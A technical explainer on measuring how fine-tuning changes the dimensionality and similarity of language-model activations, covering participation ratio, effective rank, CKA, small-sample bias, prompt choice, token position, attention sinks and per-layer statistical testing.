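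New directions with little variance barely change these measures. If fine-tuning adds ten directions of variance 0.1 to the original twenty, the subtraction gives about one new direction, and the outside share is 4.8%. Giaffar and colleagues found the same insensitivity in synthetic data. They made pairs of datasets that each had ten directions, five of them shared, with variances that fell off quickly. The shared count averaged 3.1 when the five strongest directions were shared and 0.1 when the five weakest were. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which looks for correlated combinations of the two datasets' coordinates and ignores their variance, found five shared directions in both cases.

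To find weak new directions, the usual kind in a residual stream, a researcher can examine the overlaps between individual principal directions. Giaffar and colleagues use a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the squared cosine between the i-th principal direction of one dataset and the j-th of the other. Summing a fine-tuned direction's overlaps with all the directions of the base subspace gives the fraction of that direction that lies inside the subspace, however little variance the direction carries. The sum is more reliable than any single entry because principal directions with nearly equal variances can rotate among themselves from one sample to the next.

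They tried this on the wiring of a fruit fly's brain, comparing the connections from 51 smell channels to two downstream areas. The only strong overlap was between the top principal direction of one area and the second of the other, and channels tuned to food odours, especially yeast and fermented fruit, dominated it. They compared the overlap with a noise baseline made by shuffling the wiring. Comparisons of fine-tuned models also need such a baseline, since a few small overlaps will appear by chance.

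Other similarity scores, such as Procrustes alignment, give weak directions somewhat more weight than CKA does. Procrustes alignment rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible before comparing them. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that the Procrustes score adds up the strengths of the shared patterns of variation, while the numerator of CKA adds up their squares. A shared pattern ten times as strong as another therefore counts ten times as much in the Procrustes score and a hundred times as much in CKA.

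### Comparing inputs and comparing coordinates

The table used covariance matrices, but the standard forms of CKA and ENSD use XXᵀ, where X is the centred matrix of activations with one row per input. Each entry of XXᵀ is the dot product of two inputs' centred activations, so the matrix shows which inputs the model represents as similar.

Rotating every activation doesn't change any of these dot products. If X₁ = X₀Qᵀ, then X₁X₁ᵀ = X₀QᵀQX₀ᵀ = X₀X₀ᵀ, so the standard CKA is 1 and the standard ENSD equals the participation ratio. If fine-tuning moves old information to new directions, neither measure detects the move.

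Kornblith and colleagues wanted a similarity score that, like CKA, doesn't change when representations are rotated or reflected. Reordering neurons is a special case of these transformations. It shouldn't affect the score, because there is no reason to expect two networks that start from different random weights to put the same feature in the same neuron.

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) explains the standard versions in terms of linear readouts. For a random target with one number for each input, the best linear readout is fitted from each representation, with a penalty on large weights. CKA measures how well the two readouts agree, averaged over many such targets and normalised to lie between 0 and 1. With a different scaling, the same average gives ENSD. Rotating a representation changes neither measure,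 because the weights of a newly fitted readout rotate to match.

The later layers of a fine-tuned model start from the base model's weights rather than being trained from scratch, and in some kinds of fine-tuning many of them stay frozen. Suppose an attention head in layer 20 responds to one direction of the residual stream, and fine-tuning moves the information from that direction to another. The head loses that information unless its weights change too, even though the standard CKA is still 1.

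The base model and the fine-tuned model also start with the same axes. When fine-tuning begins, the same weights write to and read from coordinate 7 of the residual stream in both models, so comparing that coordinate before and after is meaningful. This comparison isn't meaningful for two models trained separately from different random weights. If each used twenty random directions out of 4,096, the covariance version of the shared count would be about 0.1, even if they represented the same information.

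To see how much the two versions can differ, suppose each of the twenty base directions carries one signal, a number that varies from input to input. The signals are uncorrelated, and each has variance 1. This table also shows illustrative arithmetic.

| Change | Participation ratio after | Shared count from coordinates | Shared count from inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten signals move to unused directions | 20 | 10 | 20 |
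| Ten directions carry new signals in place of old ones | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Ten directions go silent and ten unused ones carry new signals | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Ten signals spread to unused directions and also stay where they were | 18 | 12 | 18 |

The participation ratio is flat in the first three rows, and telling them apart requires both shared counts. When ten signals move to unused directions, the change is a replacement, but the layer carries no new information. When ten directions take on new signals, the change is a relocation, because all the variance stays in the base subspace. The covariance matrix doesn't change in this case, so the outside share, the principal angles and the covariance version of CKA show no change either, even though the layer now carries ten signals that it previously lacked.

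The last row is a plausible change in a residual stream, where modules add to the vector without overwriting it. If a module reads a signal from one direction and writes an equally strong copy to an unused one, the two coordinates vary together and form a single principal direction with a variance of 2, tilted 45 degrees out of the base subspace. With ten such copies, thirty coordinates vary instead of twenty, and a third of the variance lies outside the base subspace. The participation ratio nevertheless falls from 20 to 18 because the variance is spread less evenly across the principal directions.

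The outside share and the principal angles have counterparts that compare activations across inputs. Kornblith and colleagues describe using linear regression to predict one representation from the other and measuring the fraction of variance explained. When the base activations are used to predict the fine-tuned ones, the unexplained fraction is the counterpart of the outside share. It is zero when ten signals only move and 50% when ten directions carry new signals. CCA is the counterpart of the principal angles. Both methods need more inputs than the layer has dimensions, because with fewer inputs a regression can fit almost anything perfectly.

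The outside share, the principal angles and the covariance versions of CKA and ENSD show whether the fine-tuned model's activity lies along the same directions as the base model's. These are the measures that can identify relocation, replacement and expansion, which are defined by directions. The standard versions of CKA and ENSD, along with regression and CCA, instead show whether the layer carries the same information about a given set of inputs. Anguita and colleagues used ENSD with the participation ratio to judge how many of a fine-tuned image classifier's dimensions came from pretraining.

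A large change in coordinates can leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues note that if the activations entering a layer are multiplied by an invertible matrix and that layer's weights by the matrix's inverse, the output stays the same. Fine-tuning is unlikely to produce an exact cancellation across a whole network, but it could produce an approximate one for a few directions. When the covariance version of the shared count drops and the standard version doesn't, a researcher should check whether the weights that acted on the old directions turned with the activations.

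## How do the number and choice of inputs change the result?

Researchers have to estimate a layer's covariance matrix from a finite number of inputs. If they use only a few, the participation ratio comes out too low, and the error grows with the true dimension. When fine-tuning increases the dimension, it therefore also increases the error, which can hide much of the change. The mixture of inputs can matter just as much, since the same fine-tuned model can appear to have lost dimensions on one set of prompts and kept them all on another.

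### Why few inputs lower the participation ratio

The plain estimate applies the usual formula directly to the recorded activations. For P inputs and Q units, *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* shows that it approximately follows

1/estimate = 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true value,

where the true value is what the formula would give with unlimited inputs and units. With a true value of 50, 200 inputs and 100 units, the estimate is about 29. The rule assumes that P, Q and the true value are all large. It also assumes that the researcher draws inputs and units independently at random, that every input produces an activation vector of about the same length, and that every unit is about equally active overall.

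The error comes from pairing inputs with themselves. The denominator of the participation ratio is the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which equals the average squared dot product between the centred activations of two independently drawn inputs. With P inputs there are P² ordered pairs, and in P of them both members are the same input. The dot product of a vector with itself is its squared length, so these self-pairs add far more than the others. If all the vectors have the same length and the true participation ratio is D, one self-pair adds as much as D ordinary pairs. Dividing by the square of the total variance gives

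1/estimate = (1 − 1/P)/D + 1/P,

which for large P is the rule above without the term for units. With a true value of 200 and 200 inputs, only one pair in 200 is a self-pair, but the self-pairs add as much as all the others together, and the estimate is about half the true value. The 1/Q term has the same origin. It appears when the recorded units are a sample from a larger population and the calculation pairs a unit with itself.

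If some activation vectors are much longer than others, the effective number of inputs is smaller than P. The paper's more general formula replaces 1/P with 1/(Pψ), where ψ is roughly the fraction of inputs with long vectors. If a tenth of the inputs have long vectors and the rest are close to zero, 1,000 inputs count as 100.

Tokens from the same text are not independent samples. Recording 100 tokens from each of 200 texts gives 20,000 activation vectors, but two tokens from the same text usually have more in common than two from different texts. The effective number of inputs is therefore somewhere between 200 and 20,000, and it is lower when tokens from the same text are more alike.

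### The corrected estimate

The corrected estimator reduces this bias by leaving out self-pairs, so it averages only over combinations in which all the inputs are different and all the units are different. Centring makes the formula longer because the subtracted mean includes every input. The full version averages over combinations of up to four different inputs, so it needs at least four. The corrected numerator and denominator are each right on average, but their ratio still has a small bias, which is usually negligible compared with the one the correction removes.

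A researcher can record every unit in a language model's layer, so the participation ratio needs correcting only for the limited number of inputs. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* tested this on a pretrained Llama 3 model with 4,096 units per layer, using 483 sentences, each translated into nine languages including English, Japanese and Kazakh. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of each sentence, measured the participation ratio for each language and averaged the results. They then repeated the measurement on random subsets of the sentences, drawing 50 subsets of each size.

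Correcting for inputs alone worked as well as correcting for both inputs and units, while correcting for units alone worked as badly as the plain estimate. With a tenth of the sentences, about 48 per language, the plain estimate was far too low. It still rose and fell across the layers in roughly the right pattern, but it missed some of the smaller differences between layers that the corrected estimate showed. A small sample may therefore be enough to tell which of two layers has the higher dimension when the difference is large, but not to measure that difference.

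Anyone who keeps only a random subset of the units, perhaps to save memory, needs both corrections. If several tokens come from the same text, the calculation also has to leave out every pair of tokens that share a text.

### A doubling that hardly shows

Suppose fine-tuning doubles a layer's true participation ratio from 200 to 400, and the researcher records every unit. The table shows the values calculated from the rule using only the input term.

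| Inputs | Estimate before (true value 200) | Estimate after (true value 400) | Apparent increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 44 | 11% |
| 200 | 100 | 133 | 33% |
| 2,000 | 182 | 333 | 83% |
| 12,000 | 197 | 387 | 97% |

If fine-tuning doubles the dimension of a model's representations, a measurement with 50 inputs shows an increase of four dimensions, which a researcher could easily dismiss as noise. Almost the whole increase is visible with 12,000 inputs, the number of texts that Liu and colleagues used.

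In principle, she could solve the rule for the true value and recover 200 from an estimate of 40, but the calculation magnifies small errors. If random variation moves the estimate by 5%, to 38 or 42, the recovered value is 158 or 263. The corrected estimator removes the bias but not this uncertainty, so using more inputs is better than correcting an estimate from very few.

The number of inputs also has to be the same before and after fine-tuning. If the true value is 300 both times, 1,000 inputs give an estimate of 231 and 2,000 give 261. A researcher who used the smaller set for the base model and the larger one for the fine-tuned model would find a 13% expansion even though the true value hadn't changed.

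The number of inputs also sets an upper limit on both the participation ratio and the effective rank. After centring, the activation vectors sum to zero, so any one of them follows from the others, and P inputs can vary along at most P − 1 directions. With 48 sentences, neither measure can exceed 47, although the layer has 4,096 units. The limit applies to any set of vectors, so a participation ratio computed from five gradients cannot exceed 5, or 4 after centring, even if the model has billions of parameters.

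Small samples also make estimates of effective rank too low. For normally distributed activations with equal variance in every direction they use, random-matrix theory predicts that when the true effective rank doubles from 200 to 400, the estimate rises only from about 121 to 156 with 200 inputs, and from about 44 to 47 with 50. The correction for the participation ratio does not apply directly, because it relies on both parts of that ratio being averages of products of activations, and the logarithm in the entropy cannot be written as a finite average of that kind. A common alternative is to compute effective rank on larger and larger subsets of the inputs and see whether it levels off. If it is still rising at the full sample, the estimate is too low by an unknown amount.

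### Small samples make CKA too high

The plain version of standard CKA, the similarity score that compares two representations input by input, has the same self-pairs. Here they inflate the score. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for two unrelated matrices of random numbers. When both have d units and N inputs, it simplifies to

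CKA ≈ d / (d + N + 1).

With 4,096 units and 200 inputs, two matrices that have nothing in common score 0.95. With 12,000 inputs they still score 0.25.

The same researchers compared brain recordings with the layers of two image-recognition networks. As a control, they shuffled the recordings so that each brain response was paired with the wrong image. Shuffling left plain CKA unchanged for magnetic recordings and lowered it only slightly for brain scans. A debiased version, which removes the contribution of the self-pairs, correctly gave zero for the shuffled data. With the real data, it showed a small similarity for the scans and none for the magnetic recordings, so most of the apparent similarity was an artefact.

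Real representations are less spread out across dimensions than random numbers, so plain CKA between two unrelated ones depends on the number of inputs and the representations' participation ratios rather than their number of units. If both participation ratios are 200, plain CKA is about 0.5 with 200 inputs and 0.02 with 12,000.

Using too few inputs can make a fine-tuned model look more like its base model than it is. Suppose a layer uses 200 directions of equal variance, and fine-tuning replaces 100 of them with 100 previously unused ones. Multiplying CKA by the participation ratio gives the number of shared directions, and subtracting that from the participation ratio gives the number of new ones. The true CKA is 0.5 and the true participation ratio is 200, so there are 100 shared directions and 100 new ones. With 200 inputs, plain CKA is 0.75 and the plain participation ratio is 100,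 which gives 75 shared directions and only 25 new ones instead of 100.

The covariance version of CKA errs in the opposite direction in this example, giving 0.375. Its self-pairs use the dot product between the two models' activations for the same input, and the replaced directions add nothing to that product. Leaving out the self-pairs corrects this version too.

Chun and colleagues found that the usual debiased CKA is too low when each representation is only a random sample of units, and that this error grows with the participation ratio. If two perfectly aligned representations have a participation ratio of 200 and a researcher samples 200 units from each independently, the expected score is about 0.5. Recording every unit avoids this problem too.

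### The choice of prompts

A layer's participation ratio depends on both the model and the distribution of inputs, so it has no single correct value, even with unlimited inputs. Changing the inputs can change the ratio more than most fine-tuning would.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* gives an extreme example of how prompts can change the result while the models stay the same. Replacing a plain request for a metaphor with a prompt that told each model it was a poet known for startling imagery raised the participation ratio of the pooled response embeddings from 13.8 to 44.8, averaged over the twelve topics. In a check on the topic of time, with 13 of the 15 models, asking for a metaphor "involving" time instead of "about" time raised the effective rank by 3.4 to 4.6. These measurements use embeddings of the models' outputs, so they don't show how much the internal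 activations changed.

The larger value also didn't clearly mean more ideas. When another language model sorted a sample of the responses by core idea, the effective number of ideas was 3.34 for the plain prompt and 3.99 for the poet prompt, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. These counts are uncertain because many responses, especially those to the poet prompt, didn't fit any common idea.

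Fine-tuning often changes a model's style, so if the base and fine-tuned models each write their own responses to the same prompts, their activations will differ partly because the text differs. Giving both models the same fixed responses removes this difference from the comparison, but those responses may be unlike anything the fine-tuned model would write.

The researcher also has to decide whether those texts should resemble the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning can have a strong effect on a narrow kind of input and almost none on others, as with the RoBERTa model fine-tuned on dialogues. Measuring on general prompts heavily dilutes such an effect.

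Suppose a base model's activations have variance 1 in each of 100 directions. Fine-tuning teaches the model to add a fixed vector of length 10, in an unused direction, whenever a user asks for medical advice. The squared length of this shift is 100, as large as the average squared distance of a base activation from the mean. If a share s of the prompts are medical, the variance along the new direction is

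100 × s × (1 − s),

which is only 0.99 when 1% of the prompts are medical.

| Medical prompts | Added variance | Participation ratio | Effective rank | Outside share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 101 | 101 | 1% |
| 10% | 9 | 66 | 91 | 8% |
| 50% | 25 | 22 | 66 | 20% |
| 100% | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0% |

All four rows describe the same fine-tuned model. On general prompts, the participation ratio rises from 100 to 101, a change too small to notice. On medical prompts alone, every activation gets the same shift, so centring removes it. On a mix of the two, the shift adds enough variance along one direction to lower both measures.

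Testing on the inputs most like the training data may not reveal the change. It is better to group the prompts by kind and compare each group's mean activation before and after fine-tuning. The medical group's mean moves by 10, and the other groups' means don't move. Each group also needs enough prompts. If 1% of requests are medical, a random sample of 200 has a 13% chance of containing no medical requests.

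If the available prompts are in the wrong proportions, a researcher can reweight them. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* gives each input a weight equal to its frequency in the intended distribution divided by its frequency in the sample. She can then estimate the participation ratio for several mixtures from one set of recordings, provided every kind of prompt is present. Reweighting can't make a few prompts as informative as many. If the sample had only two medical prompts, for example, giving them a large weight would make the result depend heavily on those two.

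### Variation within and between prompts

If a model gives several responses to each prompt, its activations vary for two reasons. The responses to one prompt differ from each other, and the average response differs from prompt to prompt. With the same number of responses for every prompt, the covariance matrix splits exactly:

pooled covariance = average covariance within prompts + covariance of the prompt means.

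The total variance splits in the same way, but effective rank and participation ratio do not. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* uses this split with models in place of prompts. For each wording and topic, it measures the variation among one model's 50 responses, among the 15 models' average responses, and among all 750 responses. Switching to the poet prompt raised the effective rank from 17.4 to 28.9 within a model, from 6.47 to 8.14 between the models' averages, and from 43.7 to 120.2 for the pooled responses.

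These three levels are hard to compare because they have very different numbers of inputs. The value can't exceed 49 within a model, 14 between models, or 749 for the pooled responses. Within a model, the participation ratio rose from 9.3 to 19.2. Removing the 1/P term for 50 responses changes these values to about 11 and 31, so the true gain may be considerably larger than the reported one. The pooled values hardly change, going from 13.8 and 44.8 to 14 and 48. With the poet prompt, much of the gap between one model and the pool may therefore come from sample size. The adjusted numbers are only approximate because the rule's assumptions hold less well for values this small.

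Separating the variance within prompts from the variance between them can reveal a change from fine-tuning that the pooled value misrepresents. Suppose the responses to each prompt vary with variance 1 in 50 directions, and the prompt means vary with variance 1 in 20 others. The pooled participation ratio is 70. If fine-tuning makes the responses more consistent, cutting the variance within prompts to a quarter, the pooled value drops to 46, which looks like a large loss of dimensions. But the participation ratio is still 50 within prompts and 20 between them, and the model still uses all 70 directions. Only the total variance within prompts shows that the responses became more consistent, so a researcher should report the total variance at each level along with the dimension.

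### Noise and repeated measurements

Random noise raises both measures because it usually adds a little variance in many directions. For example, a layer of 4,096 units might vary along only twenty directions, each with variance 1. Adding independent noise with a variance of 0.01 to every unit would raise the participation ratio from 20 to 179 and the effective rank from 20 to about 1,320, even with unlimited inputs. A small sample lowers both measures, so the two errors can partly cancel and produce a plausible but wrong number.

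Running a fixed text through a fixed model gives nearly the same activations every time, so this kind of noise is less of a problem for language models than for brain recordings. But it returns when the text itself is random. In the example with 50 directions within prompts and 20 between them, suppose the researcher estimates each prompt's mean from five responses. A fifth of the variance within prompts remains in those means, so the measured participation ratio between prompts is 41 instead of 20. With 50 responses per prompt, the ratio is 22.

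Measuring everything twice can remove this error. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* corrects brain recordings by multiplying activations from one presentation of an image by activations from another. The signal is the same both times and the noise is independent, so the noise averages out of the product. Responses to prompts allow a split-half version of this idea. The researcher divides the responses to each prompt i into two random halves and computes the mean activation of each half, aᵢ and bᵢ. After centring, with many prompts,

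total variance between prompts = average of aᵢ·bᵢ,

sum of squared eigenvalues = average of (aᵢ·bⱼ)(bᵢ·aⱼ) over different prompts i and j.

The participation ratio is the square of the first quantity divided by the second. The method never multiplies a half-mean by itself, so the noise averages out, and there are no self-pairs because i and j always differ. The method can't remove anything that both halves share. For example, if a typo in a prompt affects every response to it, that effect counts as signal.

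The result also varies between training runs, and repeating the measurement on the same model can't show by how much. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a small GPT-2-style model eight times, changing only the initial weights and the order of the data. The participation ratio of the early layers ranged from 98.4 to 106.7 in the five runs that reached similar quality, and from 30.3 to 45.7 in the three that trained poorly. Fine-tuning runs that start from the same base model may vary less, but a researcher who has fine-tuned only once can't tell whether a change of a few percent would happen again with a different random seed.

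## How do the choice of layer and token position change the result?

Each layer has its own spectrum, and fine-tuning can raise the effective rank of some layers while lowering that of others. A layer also produces one vector per token, so a researcher has to choose which tokens' vectors to include in the covariance matrix.

### Opposite changes in one model

Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 28 layers of width 1,024, to forecast time series. They sorted the values of each series into 1,024 bins and gave each bin the number of an existing token, so the model could predict the next value the same way it had predicted the next word. At every saved checkpoint, they ran 10,000 validation windows of 512 values through the model and computed each layer's effective rank from the eigenvalues of the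 centred covariance matrix, using the vectors at every position except the first.

Averaged over the 28 layers, effective rank on time series fell from about 50 to about 27. The early and late layers lost effective rank, but the middle layers, roughly 8 to 17, gained it. When the researchers trained the same architecture from random weights, the average fell from about 440 to about 10 within 500 steps, and every layer lost effective rank.

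With slightly different numbers, the average could stay the same even though every layer changed. If ten middle layers rise from 30 to 48 and the other eighteen fall from 40 to 30, the average is 36.4 before and after fine-tuning.

The kind of input also mattered. On ordinary text, fine-tuning reduced the model's average effective rank from about 165 to about 25 and made the model much worse at predicting text. Some of the drop in rank may come from the reused token numbers, since training on time series changed the embeddings of tokens that also occur in text.

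Roger and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning shifts capacity from the ends of the network to its middle and reuses directions that language training had already formed. The effective ranks support the claim about capacity better than the claim about reuse, because a middle layer's effective rank can rise either when variance spreads more evenly over old directions or when the model adds new ones.

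Their evidence for reuse comes from other experiments. In one, they trained a shared dictionary of features on the activations of the original and fine-tuned models, and found features that responded to both text and time series, mostly in layers 7–10. This shows that the two models share some features, but it doesn't rule out new directions elsewhere. The study used only one pretrained model, and its list of settings gives a single random seed.

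A change in a layer's rank also doesn't show that the layer matters for the task. In one version, the researchers trained only the input embeddings and the output head. Disabling components in that version suggested that an attention head and the MLP in layer 1 were critical for predicting periodic series, though the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measure only the last layer. They justify this by showing that effective rank went through the same phases at every depth during pretraining. That may be reason enough for studying pretraining, but in the time-series model the last layers moved in the opposite direction from the middle ones.

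Researchers also average over examples, and the result depends on whether they average before or after computing the effective rank. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) averages the spectra of different examples and training runs, then computes one effective rank. Suppose the spectra of two examples have shares of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5). Their effective ranks are 1.38 and 2, which average 1.69, but the averaged spectrum (0.7, 0.3) has an effective rank of 1.84.

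### Why researchers drop the first token

An attention head's weights on the tokens it can see must add up to 1, even when none of those tokens is useful. In many models, most of the weight then goes to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. This token often also has a massive activation, meaning its vector is far longer than any other.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, measured the length of the first token's vector and the entropy of the spectrum in six models on about 7,500 maths problems. The length jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, typically within the first few layers, and the entropy dropped at the same layers.

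They also proved that the drop has to happen. Let X be the matrix of one prompt's activations, with a row for each token and no centring. For any unit vector v, the squared length of Xv is at most σ₁², the square of the largest singular value. If v points along the first token's vector, the first row alone contributes M, the squared length of that vector, and the other rows can't contribute less than zero. So σ₁² ≥ M. If the squared lengths of all the other tokens' vectors add up to R, then

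share of the largest direction ≥ M / (M + R).

When M is 99 times R, one direction holds at least 99% of the total, whatever the other tokens do.

To check the cause, the researchers removed the first layer's MLP output for the first token in Llama 3 8B. The entropy then stayed at 0.4–0.5 instead of falling to 0.02 (an effective rank close to 1), and the attention sink disappeared.

Pooling many texts and centring the result doesn't solve the problem. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that, after one particular layer, the first token's vector points in almost the same direction for every input. Suppose each text has 512 tokens, and all tokens but the first vary equally in 200 directions, with a total variance of 1 and a mean of zero. If the first token is always the same vector of length 100, perpendicular to those directions, it adds a variance of

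100² × (1/512) × (511/512) ≈ 19.5

along one direction. The effective rank is then 1.57 and the participation ratio 1.1, although 511 of every 512 tokens use 200 directions evenly.

The effective rank rises by 9% if fine-tuning shortens the first token's vector by 10%, but by only 3% if it doubles the number of directions that all the other tokens use, from 200 to 400.

Leaving out position 0, as Roger and colleagues did, removes most of this effect, but other tokens, such as punctuation marks, can also have massive activations. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* instead excludes any vector whose length is more than five standard deviations from the average. Fine-tuning could change the sink itself, so the length and direction of the excluded vectors are worth reporting separately.

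The first token can also affect the vectors that remain. If many tokens attend strongly to it, they all receive multiples of the same vector. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) shows how this can add one dominant direction to the attention output, assuming that all tokens pass on vectors of similar size. The effect would be small if the first token passes on a vector close to zero, as Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe.

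### Last token, every token or an average

Li and colleagues use the last token of each text because the model predicts the next token directly from that token's final-layer vector, and because only the last token can draw on the whole text. Roger and colleagues use every position but the first. A third option is to average the vectors within each text, so that each text contributes one vector.

The changes these measures detect depend on the layer and token position. Suppose a model's activations have variance 1 in each of 20 directions that depend on the text as a whole, such as its topic, and variance 1 in each of 100 other directions, along which they vary independently from token to token. Each text has 100 tokens and ends with a full stop, so the last token's activations don't vary in those 100 directions. The table gives the participation ratio for three kinds of fine-tuning.

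| Change | Every token | Text averages | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 120 | 22 | 20 |
| Token directions double to 200 | 220 | 24 | 20 |
| Text directions double to 40 | 140 | 42 | 40 |
| Ten new directions, used only at the last token | 120 | 22 | 30 |

Averaging 100 tokens divides the variance along the token directions by 100, so the average mostly reflects what a text's tokens have in common. The last row is a plausible result of training a model to decide how to begin its answer once the user's message ends, and that change appears only at the last token.

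The best way to choose or combine tokens varied in studies that compared them for other purposes. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) looked for environmental, social and governance topics in sentences. The last token worked best for environmental topics. For social and governance topics, taking the largest value of each coordinate over all the tokens worked best, which preserves a signal that only a few tokens carry. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (2025) found that averages gave the best match between translations of the same sentence. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026), an informal check with last tokens gave similar patterns to averages but a weaker signal. None of these comparisons measured effective rank, so they don't show which choice best detects a change in dimension.

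### Comparing layers at different depths

The residual stream tends to grow as modules add to it. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) argues that if each module adds an independent vector of length 1, the squared lengths add up, so the stream's length after L additions is about √L. After 25 additions, a module would have to add a vector of length 5 to match the stream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the layers' contributions became much smaller relative to the stream near the middle of the network and stayed small until the last few layers.

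Effective rank and participation ratio don't depend on overall scale, so they don't change when the residual stream's variance grows by the same factor in every direction. But this growth makes a new direction harder to detect in later layers. If the stream's total variance equals the number of additions so far, a new direction with variance 0.25 accounts for 5.9% of the variance after 4 additions and 1% after 25.

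Because the residual stream is a running sum, a direction that fine-tuning adds in layer 4 can still be there in layer 20. A change measured at layer 20 may therefore have started in an earlier layer. To find where a change starts, a researcher can subtract the vector entering each layer from the vector leaving it, leaving only what that layer added.

Each module reads a normalised copy of the stream, made by scaling every token's vector to about the same length and then multiplying each coordinate by a learned factor. This can change the spectrum greatly. In the example with the long first token, normalisation without the learned factors raises the effective rank from 1.57 to about 200, because the first token's vector then has about the same length as the others. Both the raw stream and the normalised copy are reasonable to measure, but their values aren't comparable. If a program normalises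 only the last layer's vectors before returning them, that alone will make the last layer seem different from the others.

### The stream and a single component's output

A researcher can also measure what one attention module or MLP writes, before the model adds it to the stream. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* found that MLP outputs, like the stream, have an effective rank of about 90% of the full dimension, well above that of attention outputs. Much of the difference came from the matrix that combines the heads' outputs, which strongly shrinks some directions. (The 90% for the stream seems to conflict with the value of 165 out of 1,024 that Roger and colleagues found on text. But *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* uses singular values and Roger and colleagues use eigenvalues, which give a lower result.)

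The rank of a component's output doesn't predict how adding that output will change the rank of the residual stream. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) recorded the stream before attention, after attention and after the MLP in two models on three datasets. At the bottleneck layer, adding the attention output raised effective rank by an average of 5.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3% to 10.6%. Adding the MLP output lowered it by 6.6%, with an interval of 1.7% to 12.9%. Attention raised the stream's rank even though its output had a lower rank than the MLP's, which can happen when a component adds variance to directions that were weak. Because the two changes nearly cancel, measuring only at the start and end of the layer would have shown little change.

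Measuring one component makes its changes easier to detect. If a head's output accounts for 2% of the stream's variance and fine-tuning moves all of it to new directions, the outside share of the head's output could reach 100% while the stream's rises by only about two percentage points. However, later layers read the whole stream, so the component measurement doesn't show how large the change is in their input.

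### Does fine-tuning change later layers more?

Many practitioners freeze the early layers during fine-tuning or put adapters only in the late ones, assuming that late layers change most. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, tested this in 240 runs with 15 models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. He averaged the activations of 290 texts over their tokens, compared them before and after fine-tuning at seven depths, and fitted a line to the amount of change across depth. He measured the change with the Procrustes distance and 1 minus the standard CKA, neither of which measures rank or detects a pure rotation.

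The change increased towards the output in 189 of 190 ordinary runs. Later layers also changed more in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*. But later layers are closer to where training computes the error and often receive larger gradients, so they might change more simply because their weights move further. To test this, Billa rescaled the updates after every training step so that each layer's weights changed by 0.1% of their size.

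The result depended on the model and the training objective. When OPT-125m continued training on next-token prediction, the slope rose from 0.208 to 0.296 with equal steps across layers, so larger updates in the later layers couldn't explain the slope. In Pythia-160m, equal steps reduced the slope from 0.131 to zero. In OPT, the MLP receives the residual stream after attention has added to it, while in Pythia attention and the MLP take the same input. But at a larger scale, both designs had a positive slope with equal steps, and it was steeper in Pythia-1.4B (0.265) than in OPT-1.3B (0.099).

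With SimCSE, an objective that trains a model to tell sentences apart, the slope vanished or turned negative in all four text-generating models that Billa tested this way. He attributes this to early-layer gradients so close to zero that scaling them up mostly amplifies noise. These runs are therefore weaker evidence that gradient size caused the original slope.

The depth profile reflects both gradient size and structure, in proportions that vary by case. Accumulation may also explain part of the slope that remains with equal steps, because each layer receives the changes from all the layers before it. Billa didn't test instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how far the result extends to the training that produces assistants.

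Massive activations could also affect these profiles. In GPT-2 and OPT, the final layer accounted for 98–100% of the total change in CKA, compared with 41% in BERT-base. If the first token always has the same vector of length 1,000, it adds a vector of length 10 to the average of a 100-token text and one of length 5 to the average of a 200-token text. The averages then vary strongly along that vector's direction as text length changes, both before and after fine-tuning. CKA gives most weight to the directions with the most variation, so it could stay near 1 in the middle layers even if much else had changed.

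### Some layers will change by chance

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found brain regions that seemed to respond. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the mistake with a language model. It takes an untrained BERT model with random weights and tests whether each principal component at each layer correlates with the sentiment of 300 film reviews. Several combinations of layer and component pass the usual 5% significance threshold.

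If there is no real change in any of 28 layers and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one layer shows a significant change at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁸, or 76%. A researcher who tries two measures and three choices of token position at every layer makes 168 comparisons and should expect about eight false positives.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 28 layers, the threshold becomes 0.18%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected proportion of false positives among the layers that pass.

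Neighbouring layers of a residual stream aren't independent, because most of what one contains passes to the next. The chance of a false positive somewhere in the network is therefore below 76%, but one that occurs will often extend over several adjacent layers. This means a run of layers that all change in the same direction can be closer to a single observation than to several independent ones.

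A noise baseline can account for the choice of layer. The researcher makes 100 copies of the base model and adds random changes to their weights, matching the size of the fine-tuning update in each layer. For each copy, she records the largest change in effective rank at any layer. If that change is below 6% in 95 of the copies, a change above 6% in the fine-tuned model is larger than a random update of the same size would usually produce.

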